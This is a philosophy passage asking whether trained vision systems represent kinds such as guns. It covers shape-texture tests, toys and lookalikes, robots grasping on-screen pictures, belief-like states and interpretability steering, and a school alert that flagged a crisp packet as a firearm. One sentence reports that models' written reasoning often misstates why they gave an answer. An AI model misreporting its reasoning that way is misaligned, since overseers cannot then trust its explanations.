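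*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still rely mostly on texture when tested on a new set of pictures in which shape and texture conflict, and that using language to guide their training shifts them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training networks on a "visual diet" modelled on human development also produces shape-based recognition.

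However, the 2019 test is less reliable than its wide use suggests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the test's pictures and in their own new set. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the 2019 pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and only 0.29 on textures, compared with 0.98 and 0.80 for the new set. The low agreement on textures makes it hard to interpret results in which a network ignores them.

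Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers score the test. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Researchers also usually count only the network's preference among a few permitted labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed every label the networks had learned, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the 2019 pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. About three-quarters of the answers matched neither. With the new pictures, the networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. These figures show that the networks can use both, but not that they prefer texture, because the shapes and the textures come from different categories.

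In the original pictures, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as special training against texture did on the original pictures. Some of the apparent preference for texture may therefore come from how much of the picture the texture fills.

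Even a perfect version of this test couldn't establish that a network represents kinds, because it shows only which visible features the network relies on. A network that always went by shape would be doing what conservatives think human vision does, and it would label a replica gun "gun". The pictures also have no correct label, because something with the shape of a keyboard and the texture of an elephant is neither a keyboard nor an elephant. The test therefore can't show whether a network has mistaken one kind of thing for another.

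### Toys, statues and pictures of things

Toys and statues make a better lookalike test, because a toy dog clearly isn't a dog. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 500 pictures of real things and 700 of lookalikes, including toys, sculptures, drawings and chance resemblances, across 16 categories such as dogs, snakes, cars and houses. They tested an early version of CLIP by comparing each picture with two phrases like "a photo of a real dog" and "an image of an object that looks like a dog". With the best wording, CLIP matched 81% of the pictures to the right phrase. With some other wordings it matched only about 59%, barely above the 58% it would get by calling everything a lookalike.

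CLIP's internal states carried more information than these answers suggest. For each category, Cohen and colleagues subtracted the average state for real things from the average state for lookalikes. They averaged these differences across 15 categories and used that average to sort pictures from the remaining category. The sorting was correct 88% of the time. Combining this method with a suitable phrase raised the figure to about 95%, though the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best. The information used in the sorting, whatever it is about, is therefore not specific to one category, such as dogs or cars.

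Pushing a picture's state in the "real" or "lookalike" direction before passing it to a captioning system improved the captions. The captioning system could therefore use the distinction between real things and lookalikes, which a probe alone wouldn't have shown.

It is less clear what the information is about. Statues and drawings usually look different from living animals, so CLIP may represent only that something looks like stone, plastic or ink. Cohen and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying materials, colours and lighting, but a person could still tell their lookalikes from the real things by sight, so some visible difference must have remained. A perfect replica would have no such difference. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, has the same limitation. Its pictures contain an object that someone might mistake at a glance for another kind of thing, but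 its rules require the object to be clearly recognisable. A model could therefore avoid the mistake by representing the object's shape more precisely.

*PointVLA* (2025) describes a test in which experimenters replaced a real object in a robot's packing task with a picture of it on a screen. OpenVLA and DexVLA, two systems that control a robot from ordinary camera images, tried to grasp the picture, and DexVLA repeatedly tried to pick up detergent that wasn't there. PointVLA, which also receives three-dimensional information, didn't try to grasp the picture.

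OpenVLA and DexVLA made a mistake whether or not a researcher stipulates it, because nobody can pick up a picture of a bottle and pack what it shows. This makes it easier to say that their states misrepresented something than to say the same of a classifier that calls a replica "gun". But PointVLA succeeded because it used three-dimensional information to detect that the space was empty, and emptiness is a low-level property. A solid dummy bottle would presumably have fooled it, and it would have packed the dummy just as smoothly. The test therefore shows that PointVLA can distinguish a solid object from a flat picture, but it doesn't show that PointVLA represents detergent.

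### Disagreements that remain

Conservatives can explain most of these results by saying that the network has learned what each kind of thing looks like. A result from 2021 is harder for them to explain. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some single units in CLIP respond to the same subject in very different forms. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, to Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider", which have no shape or texture in common that would explain the response.

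But this supports liberalism about kinds less than it might seem to. If the unit represented that a spider was present, it would be wrong whenever it responded to the written word "spider". It seems more likely to represent a topic, which would be useful for matching pictures with captions. The same researchers found that CLIP could label an apple "iPod" when a note with that word was stuck to it. A unit that responds to many different things may represent something more abstract than an appearance without representing what kind of thing is in front of the camera.

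In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that a network's units or layers represent individual aspects of the world. Duede compares a trained network with a highly idealised scientific model, which can represent a system as a whole even though most of its parts correspond to nothing in particular. This is a good reason not to infer much from the images that activate a single unit most strongly. It is less persuasive against interventions like those Geiger and colleagues describe, in which researchers look for patterns across many units and test what happens when they change them.

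Other researchers hope to learn about content by comparing networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, the similarities they assign to pairs of inputs agree more closely, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that we can't learn from such agreement what any state represents. Two networks might both place a pistol closer to a revolver than to a drill while representing only how these objects look. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who found that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models.

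Landau and Keren think Fodor's disjunction problem, which arose earlier for guns and replicas, is still unsolved for networks. They favour looking at the function a state serves, including how later parts of the system use it. Like Nicholas Shea, they think a network's states can get such functions from learning.

This approach is hard to apply to an ordinary classifier, because the classifier uses the state only to produce a label, and the label "gun" is equally useful for sorting guns and for sorting things that look like them. Suppose instead that a robot had to collect working guns, and was penalised in training each time it brought back a replica. If it learned to check an object's weight or test the trigger before deciding, it would be treating the object's look as a clue to whether it was a working gun. We would then have a much better reason to say that some of the robot's states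 represent guns, though those states might not be visual.

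## Applying the justification test to trained systems

To apply the justification test to a perceptual state, you ask which beliefs the state could justify without help from other beliefs. When you glimpse the stranger's hand, the glimpse and the belief about the gun are both yours. A network that labels pictures may have no beliefs, though the guard who reads its labels does. So we first have to decide whether to ask about belief-like states inside the network or about the beliefs of the people who use it. Silins and Werner state their principles for human experience and don't defend extending them to networks in either way.

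### Belief-like states inside the system

Suppose a vision-language model answers questions about a photograph of a gun on a table. The part that produces the answers may contain a state that works like a belief that there is a gun on the table, and we can ask whether the model's visual state justifies it.

Finding that the concept of a gun is active in a model doesn't show that the model has judged an object to be a gun, since the concept might be active because the model has judged that the object isn't one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He therefore wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that there is a gun on the table or having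 the goal of finding one.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling a state belief-like. The state should usually be accurate on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth. It should be coherent, so that a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" also accepts "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whatever the subject. The model should also use it in deciding what to say.

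Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built to sort true statements from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes were right over 80% of the time. When the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had presumably picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

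None of the four standards requires a belief to be justified. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test and explains less of a model's success. They note that we control what a model learns from, so we could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon. If someone had labelled every drill in the training pictures "gun", the model's false belief that a drill is a gun might be reasonable. A visual state could therefore justify a state that meets the standards, but that state may not be justified.

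It may also be unclear what a network's belief-like state is about, whereas your belief about the stranger is clearly about guns. If researchers find the network's state by training a probe on pictures in which replicas are labeled as guns, the state may mean only that something looks like a gun. Showing that the visual state supports it would then be no evidence about whether either state represents guns.

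Chalmers suggests a way to avoid this problem. In his view, theories that explain content by the information a state carries work well for perception, while theories that appeal to how a system uses a state work better for abstract concepts. A language model can use a belief-like state in many ways. The state might lead the model to say that the object could kill someone, and it might disappear when you add that the object is solid plastic, while another state, which represents that the object looks like a gun, remains. That would be good evidence that the first state is about guns, and it wouldn't assume anything about the visual state.

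The test also requires the visual state to support this belief immediately. Researchers could look for belief-like states about the object's outline and colour, hold them fixed, and replace the visual state with one from a photograph of a drill. If the model's belief that there was a gun disappeared, it couldn't have depended only on those states. Nobody can do this experiment on a person. Werner's argument seems to require asking people what shapes they saw, and the experiment would improve on that.

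But the model might still rely on a background belief about what guns look like. According to Chalmers, a network would encode its active attitudes in its activations and its inactive ones in its weights. Whatever enables the model to recognise guns is in its weights too. Researchers could describe those weights either as storing a belief that things with this look are guns or as a capacity to recognise guns, which is what McDowell thinks people have. The first description would be more plausible if the model could use the same weights to answer a written question about what guns look like.

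The test is also harder to apply because nobody has established where perception ends in a network. If researchers move the border a few layers later, a step they had counted as the model forming a belief becomes part of its perception. A vision-language model's separate image-processing part provides a convenient border, but engineers put it there for engineering reasons.

### States that a model can report

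One way to narrow down which states count as beliefs is to look for those the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal states that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what they call the "J-space".

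When researchers told the model to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

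The model also reasons with these states. When it was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" state with the "ant" state changed its answer from 8 to 6.

However, the model doesn't use these states for everything. In another experiment, researchers swapped its "Spanish" state for its "French" one while it read a Spanish passage. Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It isn't obvious which language the model believed it was reading. A robot might similarly report that an object was a phone while handling it as a gun, and the justification test would give different results depending on which state we treated as its belief. Anthropic also says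 that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts, so counting only reportable states as beliefs would leave out much of what the model appears to have learned.

A state can also be available for report without being justified. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then activated the direction for "lightning" while it processed the prompt. The model reported detecting a thought about lightning. If they had activated "gun" while a model processed a picture of a banana, and it had reported that the picture showed a gun, nothing in the picture would have supported the report. *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* draws a similar contrast. You might believe that someone is watching you because you unconsciously saw them looking, which the paper counts as a reason, or because you had a bump on the head, which isn't one. Activating "gun"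 would be like the bump, since it would cause the report without giving a reason for it.

### When information counts as a reason

In the ordinary case, the model outputs "gun" because its visual state has passed on information about the picture. A simple reliabilist can say that this justifies the model's belief, provided the process usually produces true beliefs. But then asking about justification would add nothing to what we could learn by measuring the model's reliability.

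People who think justification requires more than reliability will ask whether the model treats the visual state as a reason. Chalmers's proposed "reason logging" could help by recording which of a system's attitudes played a substantial part in forming which others. However, one attitude can help cause another without supporting it. If a model took a wrench for a gun partly because of the race of the person holding it, the log would show that connection, but we would still have to judge that it was a bad reason. We can't rely on the model's own account either, because, as Chalmers notes, models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer.

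Testing how the model responds to new evidence would be more informative. If you tell the model that every gun in the photograph is a film prop, its confidence that there is a working gun should fall while its visual state stays the same, much as people who learn that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal still see them as unequal. If you tell it that the photograph was taken on a Tuesday, its confidence shouldn't change. A sceptic could object that the model has only learned how people answer after such warnings, so researchers should check that its belief-like states change along with its answers.

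This would also distinguish the model from simpler devices. Chalmers's notion of a generalized attitude doesn't require a mind, and it is broad enough that a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. It would be strange to call the thermostat justified, because you can't give it a reason to doubt its sensor. A model that responds appropriately to such reasons is a much better candidate for having justified beliefs.

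Even so, passing this test wouldn't settle whether the visual state represents guns. The state might represent only a shape that later layers use to classify objects as guns. Conservatives can say the same about human experience.

### The beliefs of people who use the system

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank tells her that the designers trained the network to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same program could have assessed political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever look outside the system for what gives its outputs their content, starting with the idea that the outputs' causal history does.

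Someone who knew nothing about the network's history would learn nothing about Lucie from seeing "550", so the number doesn't by itself justify any belief about her creditworthiness. The label "gun" is easier to understand, but you still need a reason to think the system applies it correctly, just as you need a reason to trust a thermometer. So neither Werner's principle nor Belief to Experience applies, since both concern what a state can justify by itself.

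If you believe there is a gun because the screen says "gun", you are trusting a word that means "gun" because of how English speakers use it. Your belief would be just as justified if the network's internal state represented only things that look like guns. This is true even if we can sometimes trust machines without first checking that they are trustworthy, as we arguably can with people.

An example with invented figures shows how much users depend on background knowledge. A detector catches 95% of guns, gives a false alarm on 1% of other images, and examines images of which 1 in 10,000 shows a gun. Out of a million images, 100 show guns, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms. So when it sounds an alarm, the probability that there is a gun is

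P(gun | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.94%. A user who knows these figures shouldn't believe that there is a gun, although the alarm is strong evidence of one. It makes the odds of a gun 95 times as high as they were before, because the detector is 95 times as likely to sound for a gun as for anything else.

If the same detector is used in a place where 1 image in 10 shows a gun, its alarms are correct about 91% of the time, and a user could reasonably be fairly confident in them. The network works exactly as before, so the content of its states has presumably stayed the same.

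The alarm multiplies the odds by 95 in both places, but that support is enough to justify belief in only one of them. The example therefore refutes the view that a detector represents whatever its users can justifiably believe when it sounds, but it doesn't show that content is independent of justification. Content could still depend on how strongly a state supports a claim, since the strength of support is the same in both places.

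That view has a different problem, because the alarm supports too many claims. Suppose that 1,000 of the original million images show electric drills and that the detector mistakes half of them for guns. Of the 10,094 alarms, 500 are for drills and only 95 are for guns, so an alarm makes a drill about five times as likely as a gun. Nobody would say that the detector represents drills. A defender could answer that content depends on how much the alarm multiplies the odds, and that it multiplies the odds of a drill by only about 52, which is less than for a gun. But suppose that another 100 of the million images show replica guns, and that the detector also sounds for 95 of these. The alarm then multiplies the odds of a gun or replica by about 96, slightly more than it multiplies the odds of a gun. If the strongest support fixed content, the detector would represent the broader category.

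The same arithmetic applies to human vision. If your eyes were no more reliable than the detector and guns were just as rare, you would nearly always be wrong when you took something for a gun. Wright and Cohen could say that your glimpse of the stranger's hand justifies nothing unless you also have some idea of how common guns are. A liberal can reply that the glimpse justifies your belief immediately, and that learning how rare guns are would remove this justification. This reply doesn't work for the detector, because its users never had immediate justification in the first place.

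### A snack packet taken for a gun

In October 2025, a security system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, although school safety officials had quickly determined that there was no weapon (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, CNN). According to TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student*, the security department had cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't realise this and reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the police. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) also attributes the handcuffing to miscommunication among administrators after the alert.

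The mistake doesn't establish that the system represented the packet as a gun, though it may have. As conservatives say about a phone mistaken for a gun, the internal state might have been accurate about the object's outline, and the error might have come later. The alert was false if it meant that the student had a gun, but if it meant "someone should check this image", it was a reasonable alert to send about an image that turned out to be harmless. Which it meant depends largely on how the people at the school used such alerts.

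The people involved also had different reasons for their beliefs about whether there was a gun. The security staff had good reason to believe that there wasn't one. The principal had seen an alert and didn't know it had been cancelled, so she had some reason to think that there might be one. The police relied on what the resource officer told them. These people were all responding to a single output, and what the state behind it represented can't depend on whether a message reached the principal. Anyone who holds that users' beliefs fix the content of a system's states therefore has to say which users count and what they should know.

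The incident also shows why it matters whether support is enough for belief or only for checking. With the invented detector, a 0.94% chance of a gun would justify having someone look at the image, because looking takes little effort and people could die if a gun is missed. It would hardly justify handcuffing anyone. Those figures aren't estimates for the school's system, but any system that looks for something very rare can produce mostly false alarms even if it seldom misjudges an image.

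### Systems without consciousness

If a model's visual state justified its belief that there was a gun, it wouldn't follow that the model was conscious. A reliabilist could accept the justification without taking a view on what, if anything, it is like to be the model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether subjective experience accompanies the states they study. Chalmers thinks a system's conscious states would be harder to identify than its attitudes, because identifying them might require a scientific theory of how physical or computational processes give rise to consciousness.

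Whether the test can apply to an unconscious system depends on whether Smithies or his opponents are right about unconscious perception. If Smithies is right, we can't use the test to find out what an unconscious network's visual states represent, though they could still represent guns. This is a bigger problem for the justification-based account, which would imply that these states represent nothing.

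Berger, in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, defends the opposite view with the case of TN, a man with blindsight who said he couldn't see anything but managed to walk down a corridor full of obstacles. Berger thinks TN's unconscious perception gave him evidence about where the obstacles were. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a robot that finds its way down the corridor, because Berger assumes that only genuinely mental states provide evidence. He excludes states that belong to a subsystem, such as the retina, rather than to the whole person.

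On Berger's view, two marks of genuine perception are that it presents things from the perceiver's point of view and that it interacts with the perceiver's other attitudes, such as TN's intention to walk down the corridor. A robot would have something like both features if it located a gun relative to its own arm and reached for it because it had the goal of collecting guns. An ordinary image classifier has no position in the scene it labels and no goals that its visual states could serve, so even on this view its states may not be the kind that can justify a belief.
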